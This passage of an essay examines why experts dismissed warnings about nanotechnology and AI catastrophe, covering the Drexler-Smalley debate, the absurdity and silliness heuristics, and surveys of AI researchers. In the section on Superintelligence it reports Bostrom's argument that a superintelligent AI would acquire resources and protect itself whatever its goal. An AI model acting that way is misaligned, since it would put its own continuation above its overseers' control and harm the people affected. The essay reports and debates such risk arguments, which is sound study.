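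The children's reaction has no bearing on whether assemblers are chemically possible. Smalley was right to reassure them if assemblers cannot work, but some of their worry was reasonable if such machines are possible. His monster also did not fit well with what Drexler was by then proposing, since Drexler's previous letter had said that the factories would contain no roaming nanobots.

Each side claimed to have won. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which sympathized with Drexler, concluded that Smalley had not shown why the idea could not work (KurzweilAI, *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate*, 2003). Business leaders, officials and many scientists treated the exchange as a victory for Smalley. The two men agreed more in one respect than their tone suggests. A later review by Open Philanthropy lists Drexler among those who expected more progress from "soft" methods,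 such as DNA that folds itself into shapes in solution, than from moving atoms one by one with a microscope. Drexler had already described chemistry in solution as a first step towards his factories in 2003.

### Fear of the public's fear

Many of Smalley's colleagues shared his worry about the public. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of tiny machines that runs out of control. When it appeared, the German nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl told a newspaper that frightened readers might telephone their senators, and that this could affect research funding. In April 2003 a British newspaper reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Harry Kroto, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Smalley, accused the prince of "a complete disconnection from reality". That July, *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) in Physics World described the scientists' own nightmare, that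 the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain and other countries had rejected genetically modified food.

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, examined what he called folk theories, expectations that have some basis in experience but that people may never have checked. One was the "wow-to-yuck" story, in which the public first loves a technology and then turns against it. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that genetically modified organisms had followed this course and that nanotechnologists should learn from it. Rip replied that critical debate had accompanied genetic engineering from the beginning, according to *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post about his article.

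Rip called the insiders' worry "nanophobia-phobia", the fear that other people will be afraid. His most telling example was *Prey*, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog. Many insiders expected a film of the novel to cause a major backlash. Yet among the small share of the population who had read it, more people finished it with a more favourable view of nanotechnology. Those readers had chosen a thriller about nanotechnology, so they may have liked the subject already. Rip also cited studies he had done in 1982, in which chemists expected the public to be much more negative about chemistry than it was.

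Other surveys also show little sign of panic. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, cites a 2006 survey in which 42 per cent of Americans had never heard of nanotechnology and another 27 per cent knew only a little about it. In another American survey, half of respondents expected nanotechnology to improve life over the next twenty years and 35 per cent said they did not know. Big Think reported that Dietram Scheufele and colleagues later found experts more concerned than the public about nanotechnology's health and environmental risks.

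These surveys do not rule out a later panic. People who know almost nothing about a technology may change their minds quickly after an accident. Opponents of genetically modified crops had sabotaged research sites and organised boycotts, as Times Higher Education recalled in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. The scientists therefore had some reason to think a backlash was possible, but much less reason to think one had begun.

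### The effect on American funding

The loss of funding that scientists feared did not happen. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, received substantial funding in 2000, the year of Joy's essay. A law authorising further research followed in December 2003, the same month as the Drexler and Smalley letters.

Drexler's supporters did lose a provision in the final version of that law. The House of Representatives had passed a version that called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his proposal, was technically feasible and, if so, when it might arrive and what research was needed. Many nanoscientists protested, and an officer of the Foresight Institute said that opponents had lobbied against the provision. The final law instead asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew how to do, although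 its wording still referred to manufacturing at the molecular scale. Mark Modzelewski, a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said that the legitimate scientific community had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that lawmakers funded the field with his vision in mind, rather than ordinary products such as stain-free trousers. If so, mainstream researchers benefited from the excitement about assemblers while trying to keep them off the agenda.

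It is unclear how much of this was due to fear of a public panic. Scientists who thought assemblers were impossible had a good reason not to spend money on them, and researchers competing for the same budget had a selfish one. But the House had asked for a study of whether assemblers were feasible, not for a programme to build them. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about that question, and Drexler had asked for an independent review in both of his letters.

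### Grey goo withdrawn, and a more ordinary risk

In a 2004 article, Phoenix and Drexler revised the grey goo scenario, arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. A stationary factory that depended on people for materials and instructions could do the work, which would make a runaway accident much less likely. They were now more worried that armies would use such factories to make weapons. Their argument does not rule out someone building a replicator deliberately. Promoters of mainstream nanotechnology presented the article as Drexler's admission that grey goo had been a fantasy, and many journalists repeated this, which further damaged his credibility.

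Companies were already putting nanoparticles into products. The particles' small size gives them useful properties but might also make them harmful in the body. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, called for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials, and promoters at first denied that there could be risks. A Greenpeace UK report that July did not call for a moratorium, but Modzelewski still called it "industrial terrorism". By the end of 2004, after toxicologists had presented early results and the insurer Swiss Re had compared the particles with asbestos, his alliance had joined an organisation set up to assess the risks. The promoters had treated a question about toxicology as another threat to public support, although researchers could investigate it with ordinary laboratory methods.

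Physics World had given scientists better advice, telling them to confront the problem and avoid glib answers. But it also recommended research into the ethics of nanotechnology "if only to show" that the field raised the same questions as any other new technology. Anyone who commissions a study for that purpose has already decided its conclusion. If experts would offer the same reassurance whether or not a danger was real, listeners learn nothing about the danger from hearing it.

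Smalley's promise to the children has the same problem. He may have been right that there would be no monster, but he had made clear that he thought talk of danger was bad for children and for his field. A cautious parent could reasonably wonder whether he would have said the same if assemblers were possible. That doubt does not affect his argument that few reactions would work reliably, because other chemists could check it for themselves.

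## The absurdity heuristic and the silliness heuristic as explanations of dismissal

Mark Modzelewski dismissed Drexler's proposal as science fiction without saying what was wrong with the chemistry, and the label was enough to convince many listeners. People have often dismissed the catastrophe argument about AI in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, who both wanted strange ideas to get a fair hearing, each offered a debunking explanation of such dismissals.

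### Yudkowsky on absurdity

In 1999 Yudkowsky attributed such reactions to the listener's shock level, but by 2007 he was describing them as a heuristic. He started from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Told about a shy, tidy man, for example, people guess that he is a librarian, although there are far more farmers than librarians. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that this heuristic has a mirror image, in which people think an outcome is less probable the less it resembles what a thing normally does. His examples included an egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows upward and machines that think.

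He cited no experiments and only guessed that the brain might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity. His proposal is a plausible extension of a well-studied heuristic, but it is not an established finding.

The absurdity heuristic usually works, since most objects do not fall upward. Yudkowsky described three circumstances in which it becomes a bias. The first is when people know the underlying laws. Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd a rising object seems. The second is when people have other abstract evidence, such as statistics, but reject it because it conflicts with common sense. His example was research suggesting that extra spending on medicine does not improve health, which people refuse to believe because they think of medicine as something that cures. The third is when familiar patterns do not last. He argued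 that the surface of life changes so much over fifty years that a true description of the future would usually sound absurd.

The catastrophe argument mostly depends on that last circumstance. Nobody can calculate an AI takeover as a physicist calculates the lift on a balloon. If familiar patterns are a poor guide to the next fifty years, then the strangeness of a takeover is weak evidence against it, but this does nothing to show that one is likely. Yudkowsky accepted that the future has to obey deeper rules. No surprise of the twentieth century, he wrote, broke the law of conservation of energy. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists stated it in 1850, before they counted mass as a form of energy.)

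He also suspected that people object more strongly to an absurd claim when somebody wants them to act on it. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street may just be odd, but if he also asks for your wallet and promises that the little blue man will repay you in gold, he is probably a cheat. Warnings about AI often come with a request for donations or new laws, so some of the hostility toward them may be ordinary caution about being swindled.

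### Sandberg on silliness

Late in 2012, newspapers reported that academics at Cambridge planned to study threats to human survival, including AI. Many illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, and one announced a "Terminator centre". Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, responded in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre. He argued that people use a message's surface features to judge whether it deserves any thought, and that many of these features have nothing to do with how likely the message is to be true. The table lists his four kinds of silliness, each with an invented response to the catastrophe argument.

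| Kind | What puts the listener off | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The claim seems obviously wrong, defies common sense or lacks credible experts | "Machines don't want anything." |
| Practical | Its truth would make no difference to the listener | "I couldn't do anything about it anyway." |
| Social | Taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish or link him to low-status people | "That's for people who watch too many films." |
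| Political | It has few supporters, violates something sacred or might harm the community | "Talk like that will cost us our funding." |

A reader asked whether the silliness heuristic was just the absurdity heuristic under another name. Sandberg replied that absurdity mainly covers epistemic silliness. The distinction is useful because the four kinds of silliness differ in how good a reason they give for dismissing a claim. The absence of credible experts is some evidence against a claim, and a busy person can sensibly ignore a claim that makes no practical difference, but the risk of looking foolish is not evidence. Richard Smalley's complaint that Drexler had scared children falls under political silliness, while his argument about chemical reactions fits none of the four kinds.

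Sandberg compared silliness to disgust, particularly the "yuck" reaction that makes people reject some practices as immoral before they have thought about them. Both reactions are fast and strong, and spread by association. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Rozin found that people did not want to drink juice that a dead, sterilised cockroach had touched, although they knew it was harmless. Sandberg thought silliness spreads in much the same way, so that a serious message that resembles a silly one becomes silly too, but this was an analogy and he did not measure the effect. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended disgust in 1997, arguing that revulsion at human cloning might express a wisdom that people cannot put into words. One could say the same of a programmer who finds a story about AI takeover ridiculous but can't yet say why.

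His main example of this contamination is pictures of the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. Editors want a striking contrast, such as an old university studying robot uprisings, and they illustrate the story with an image everybody knows, even when the researchers have explained that they are worried about something else. Other papers copy the story, and readers, including other journalists, base their idea of the subject on this coverage.

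The same pictures might have the opposite effect. Intelligence Explosion's *not built to think about ai* warns that people who know the film is irrelevant will still start from it and adjust too little. A random number from a wheel of fortune affects their guess at how many countries Africa has in the same way. The film would then make a robot war seem more likely while making anyone who talks about it seem sillier. An experimenter could test which effect is larger by giving people the same article with and without the robot.

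### Has "absurd" done worse than a coin toss?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy", so people would have done better to say that they did not know. For a question with two possible answers, maximum entropy means giving each a probability of 50 per cent.

Famous mistakes make this seem plausible. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers sent speech across the Atlantic by radio two years later. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear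 chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others.

Enrico Fermi's mistake was more complicated. In early 1939, just after the discovery of nuclear fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. Fermi's answer, as Szilard remembered it, was "Nuts!" Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. By the end of 1942 Fermi had built the first reactor. He had never thought a chain reaction absurd in the sense of nearly impossible, and what he dismissed was the suggestion that a ten per cent chance called for secrecy. (Yoshua Bengio has since used the two men's story in writing about AI.)

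A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that such cases are "a highly self-selected sample". People retell the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because he was wrong, but have no reason to name all the physicists who rightly laughed at perpetual motion machines. Even the de Forest case is less clear than it looks, since the jury acquitted him but convicted two of his associates. A fair test would collect everything that sounded absurd in, say, 1900 and count how much of it came true.

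Without that count, it is still possible to work out what it would have to show. Forecasters often use a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −log₂(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who always says 50 per cent pays a penalty of 1 every time. Someone who gives each absurd claim 1 per cent pays only 0.0145 when the claim is false, but 6.64 when it is true. If a share *p* of the claims come true, the average penalty is

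6.64*p* + 0.0145(1 − *p*),

which equals 1 when *p* is about 0.149. Calling things absurd therefore loses to a coin toss only if more than about 15 per cent of absurd claims come true.

| True claims out of 100 | Penalty for saying 1% | Penalty for saying 50% | Penalty for stating the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.6 | 100 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 100 | 46.9 |
| 15 | 100.9 | 100 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 134.0 | 100 | 72.2 |

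The claims that sounded absurd in 1900 include all the quack cures and prophecies of the Second Coming, so the share that came true is probably well below 15 per cent. If so, Yudkowsky's claim is false for people who mean 1 per cent by "absurd". It is more plausible for people who mean a lower probability, because the break-even share falls to 10 per cent at one in a thousand and 5 per cent at one in a million. Anyone who means zero gets an infinite penalty the first time they are wrong.

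Another commenter made a more modest criticism, which the last column supports. If a tenth of absurd claims come true, a person who gives them a 1 per cent chance does better than a coin toss but a good deal worse than someone who says 10 per cent. Extreme confidence is also hard to justify. Sandberg considered a risk of one in seven billion and supposed that each argument against it had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. It would then take at least three or four independent arguments to support an estimate that low.

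None of this gives a probability for an AI catastrophe, because the prediction is not a random draw from all the claims that sound absurd. Unlike most quack cures, it has detailed arguments behind it, but it also belongs to the class of predictions that the world is about to end, which have a very poor record.

### In defence of finding things absurd

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had to defend the heuristic after making fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper about as long as Ireland. A reader asked whether "that's absurd" was a good enough argument from someone who took AI risk seriously. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, on Astral Codex Ten, he answered that every argument ends in a judgement of that kind. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis could not build ten times more cheaply than anyone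 else. If he checked that assumption against their past projects, he would be assuming that they had no secret construction technology. He could keep checking assumptions forever, so at some point he has to trust his intuition.

This is convincing within limits. The catastrophe argument also rests on such judgements, for example that nobody has secretly solved the alignment problem. But Alexander thought there were limits on where people may stop. In conversation, he thought it fair to stop at the first level that everybody present accepts, but unfair to claim to settle a dispute and then fall back on absurdity. As a young man he had looked for replies to a book on extrasensory perception and found only people who called it ridiculous, without explaining what was wrong with the studies. By that standard, calling the catastrophe argument absurd is a poor answer in a debate with someone who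 believes it, though it may be enough among friends who don't believe it.

*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* tries to turn the gut reaction into reasons. It presents a sceptic, Bob, and a worrier, Alice. Bob's main reason is that human output has grown for 12,000 years through wars and plagues, and extinction would break the trend. He adds that clever theories often fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that Alice would gain donations or status if he believed her.

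The trend is the weakest part of Bob's argument. According to a footnote in the post, the fitted curve runs out in 2047. A commenter noted that it predicts something completely unprecedented by then, which is not what Bob wanted it to show. Output can also grow without people there to enjoy it. Another reply was that no civilisation has its own extinction in its records, so a long run of survival is less reassuring than it looks.

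Bob's most interesting reason concerns science fiction. People hear about an idea either because it is sound or because it makes a good story. Suppose that out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are sound and 100 appear in films, with 10 in both groups, and that Bob hears about every idea in either group. The 90 he hears about from elsewhere are all sound, but only 10 of the 100 from films are, so he is right to trust an idea less when he learns that it was in a film. But 10 per cent of the original 1,000 ideas are sound too. Learning that an idea was in a film therefore cancels the evidence Bob had from hearing about it, and leaves it as likely to be sound as an idea picked at random.

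The post calls the combined argument extremely strong, but still finds the case for AI risk stronger or at least as strong. In the comments, its author estimated that Yudkowsky's model implied a risk of about 99 per cent, and that allowing for the way theories fail reduced this to 60 per cent. That is a large reduction, but the risk is still too high to dismiss as ridiculous. Commenters mostly thought that such reasons for doubt should help people decide whether to examine an argument, but should count for much less once they have examined it.

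### Krueger's list

Machine-learning researchers have to make that first decision all the time, because many people want their attention. In 2019 David Krueger, himself a machine-learning researcher, suggested that many colleagues had never given the catastrophe argument a proper hearing, and that on some level they might be right. He listed eight sensible rules of thumb that the argument seems to fail:

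1. The people who raise the concern are outsiders such as Elon Musk, not experts.
2. People who warn about new technology have usually been wrong.
3. Nobody has explained concretely how it would happen.
4. It comes straight out of science fiction.
5. No experiment could prove it false.
6. Extreme predictions rarely come true.
7. The AI systems that the researcher trains are stupid.
8. It is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now.

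Krueger wrote these rules from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the argument, and he thought several rested on misunderstandings. The one about outsiders was already false, since experts had voiced the concern too. A researcher in AI safety complained that the rules were deliberate strawmen and that the list mocked people it should have tried to understand. Another commenter showed that a fairer version might include the serious point behind the rule about experiments, that researchers do better work when they find out quickly whether they are wrong. This concern had kept the commenter out of the field for years. But a rule to trust only what someone has already tested would be useless for warnings about the future, because people have to decide whether to act on them before seeing the result.

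The rules that dismissed AI risk because systems were stupid or the danger was distant depended on the state of AI, and a researcher who uses current systems would struggle to repeat them. But the poor record of alarmists and extreme predictions is as good a reason for doubt as it was in 2019, and some people who know the argument for AI risk well still give that reason weight.

Failing eight rules is less serious than it sounds, because the failures are not independent. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction would have failed several of them in 1933. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, Szilard did not know which element would work, and splitting atoms in Rutherford's laboratory used more energy than it released. Any danger without precedent is likely to look like fiction, seem extreme and contradict people's daily experience. Most imaginary dangers do the same, so the rules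 can help readers choose what to read but are much less useful for judging it afterward.

### Hanson on near and far

Robin Hanson, who had questioned the Singularity on the Extropians list, attributes such reactions to distance rather than strangeness. He relies on construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Their paper *Temporal Construal* holds that people represent distant events by a few abstract features and near ones by concrete details. For example, someone might think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about which shoes to wear when the wedding is tomorrow. *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) extends the theory from time to other kinds of distance, including that of imagined events.

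LessWrong's summary, *near far thinking*, associates the far mode with confident predictions and polarised evaluations. Hanson's *Near-Far Summary* adds that people are more idealistic in it. A technologist who thinks of superhuman AI as remote might then reduce it to a simple story and feel sure of it, whether the story is that such AI will be wonderful, will kill everyone or will never happen. This explanation therefore fits nearly every reaction. Unlike Yudkowsky's explanation, it implies that a dismissive person should begin to think in more detail as the expected date gets closer, even if the idea remains just as strange.

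A large study found little support for the psychology behind it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday action, a concrete one about how a person does it and an abstract one about why. Locking a door, for example, can mean putting a key in the lock or securing the house. In the experiment on time, some participants imagined the actions happening tomorrow and others next year. The theory predicts that the second group would choose more abstract descriptions, and it did, but only slightly, with 9.41 out of 19 against 9.09. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. Distance in space and low likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance appeared to have the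 opposite of the predicted effect until the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding nicer.

Defenders of the theory answered in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations, and reported a reanalysis and a new study that did find an effect of time. Inattention cannot explain much, because the estimate stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and her colleagues excluded everyone who had failed a comprehension check. They also found no sign that language or country changed the result. The complaint about measurement is stronger, since the whole project relied on one questionnaire. But the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory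 is Bullshit* (2022) had already concluded from a statistical analysis that the published results contained no credible evidence for the effect.

These experiments compared tomorrow with next year and did not test how people think about AI or a date as distant as 2070. People may well think about remote technology more vaguely and confidently, as Hanson says, but he can no longer cite a well-established psychological law as the reason. Yudkowsky's and Sandberg's heuristics have not failed a comparable test, but neither man had tested his own.

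### Advice to speakers and listeners

Sandberg considered several ways for researchers to avoid seeming silly. He preferred building up slowly from one sensible proposition to the next while showing good judgement, though he admitted that this might take a lifetime. He saw problems with the other approaches. Researchers could be so dull that no newspaper misreports them, for instance by studying "the risk of intelligence excursions", but then nobody would fund the work. They could speak only to important people, but those people are often even more afraid of looking foolish. Or they could play down everything radical, but they would soon be spending their time trying to silence colleagues who didn't.

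In a November 2014 post, *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, Peter Hurford argued that listeners will tolerate only so much oddness from one person, so someone who argues for veganism, cryonics and open borders all at once will persuade nobody of any of them. He advised choosing the cause that matters most and being conventional about everything else, including clothes. This treats Sandberg's social silliness as a fixed budget. The limit varies, though, because a famous professor can be more eccentric than a student, and someone who gets one odd prediction right may be taken more seriously on the next.

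Sandberg suggested that the effort listeners put into checking a claim should depend on how likely it seems, how much it would matter and how much later work the check could save. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would then deserve an afternoon's reading, while the same chance that a new programming language will catch on might not. Alexander recommended recording one's predictions. If a third of the things a person gives a 1 per cent chance happen, that person is calling things absurd too soon. He also suggested that people occasionally investigate something they feel sure about, so that someone might catch the mistakes everyone else has stopped looking for.

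If an engineer privately worries about AI but saves her weirdness points by keeping quiet, she protects her reputation, but her colleagues see one fewer sensible person who takes the danger seriously. A shortage of credible supporters helps make a message seem silly, so each engineer who stays quiet increases the risk to the next one's reputation if she speaks.

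## How technologists received Superintelligence and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked prominent colleagues to think about the long-term future of their field. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and they wrote in *Report from the Panel Chairs* that it would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, who all later argued in public about how worried people should be about AI.

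In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel's "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists", but they did not explain that comfort themselves. The closest they came to a reason was the pace of progress. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists had faced fast and urgent developments, while AI scientists were open about finding their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

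Like the nanotechnologists before them, the panel members wanted to calm the public. They also wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some thought the term "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition. Without that definition, the panel was badly placed to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was improbable.

Selman later recalled, in *Intelligence Explosion*, that warnings about risk had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. This is one man's impression, but by his account technical results changed the researchers' minds, rather than a better argument. Horvitz also stayed interested, and in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running project back to the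 panel.

The philosopher David Chalmers noticed the same resistance from outside computer science. In a 2010 paper on the singularity, he observed that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by enthusiasts. He suspected that its speculative flavour put them off, and he thought this was a shame because the argument deserved serious examination. Four years later, another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, published a book on the subject, Superintelligence.

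### Alarm, Mars and a Luddite award

Nick Bostrom, who had belonged to the Extropians list and now taught at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that such a machine could have almost any final goal, and that it would acquire resources and protect itself as a means to whatever goal it had, a tendency called instrumental convergence. He also argued that its makers might get only one chance to choose that goal well.

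Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on these two and Bill Gates, and asked what AI researchers themselves thought.

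Some replies objected to alarm about AI without addressing the argument behind it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gives an annual "Luddite" award to people it considers enemies of innovation. In January 2016 it gave the award to the alarmists who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The label fit poorly, since Musk, one of its targets, had helped found OpenAI a month earlier, and Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had also pointed to long-term risks from AI. The foundation had a real worry that frightening people would slow down useful work, but someone can share that worry without having found a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning.

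Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, objected to the timing. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already written that nobody need worry about malevolent AI for the next few hundred years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered this objection. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected, but argued for starting safety work anyway because making such a system safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

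This reply is good if the preparation really does take decades. If it takes thirty years and the machine arrives in forty, researchers have ten years to spare. But if there is a one in five chance that the machine arrives in twenty years, there is a one in five chance that they are already too late. Ng could have answered that early work is mostly wasted because nobody knows what the machine will look like, and that objection had some force in 2015. But his comparison to overcrowding on Mars is weaker than it sounds, because the colonists would have generations of warning, while an intelligence explosion, if one is possible, might come with very little.

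Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and doubted that more intelligence brings almost unlimited power. He also thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine decent values. Davis suggested that a programmer could pick some admirable people who are now dead, let the machine read their biographies, and tell it to do nothing they would seriously have objected to. His doubt about power is the stronger objection, because Bostrom's argument requires intelligence to lead to control of the physical world, and Bostrom could support that step only with analogies. Davis's proposal about values assumes that the machine will obey its instructions, and ensuring that is a large part of what Bostrom thought nobody knew how to do.

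The World Economic Forum article says that human extinction would be a side effect of what the machine was doing. A common objection did not address this argument, because critics and newspapers described the fear as one of machines waking up and turning on their makers. Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk made a different criticism, treating the worry as something like a religion.

Apart from their rhetoric, the two sides held similar views. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risks, published an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction. Musk and Hawking signed it, as did Horvitz and Selman, whose panel had been so unworried six years before. Scott Alexander's survey of what prominent researchers had said, which Krakovna quotes, found that sceptics and believers both wanted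 a few bright people to start on the problem and didn't want anybody to panic. He reported that the sceptics also kept making the point that "if you start demanding bans on AI research then you are an idiot". He agreed, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

Alexander looked for prestigious researchers who had made strong statements about the risk from AI or an approaching singularity, so his list proved that such people existed but not how common they were.

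### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote to the fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for their contributions. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that he received 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
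|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5 per cent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond that horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

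In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, complained mainly that Etzioni had not asked the experts he surveyed whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, thought that typical expert forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. By Etzioni's logic, neither Russell nor Bostrom believed in the danger they were both warning about. Dafoe and Russell added that the same figures would have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years off.

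They were right about what the answer means. "More than 25 years" is a forecast, and it becomes a dismissal only when combined with the view that distant dangers can wait. But the 20 fellows who answered "never", a quarter of the sample, did reject a premise.

The survey that Dafoe and Russell preferred also had faults. Bostrom and a colleague had written to the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of the 29 who answered, which could be as few as 15 people, gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That 15 per cent also combines outcomes that are merely bad with existential catastrophe. Still, Bostrom's question was more relevant than Etzioni's, which almost three times as many people had answered.

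Dafoe and Russell also answered Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They compared it to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity, and cited Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Etzioni replied politely that both sides wanted data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

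### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The table combines the respondent numbers in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* with the dates in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest survey. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

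| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence changed much more than the expected danger. In 2016 a typical respondent thought it was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 the figure was 18. The typical forecast was now shorter than the 25 years Etzioni used as a dividing line, although he had asked about something more advanced. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the typical answer in 2024 was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, though the two events sound almost the same.

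Opinion on the intelligence explosion had also shifted since the AAAI panel. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for one was likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chance was about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided about whether an explosion was possible and when it might come. Many researchers still reject the idea, but one of the field's largest conferences has since accepted a workshop on AI that improves itself.

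According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 2023 survey asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A respondent who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines should therefore give a high number. The 2016 figure comes from a different question, in which people divided 100 per cent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

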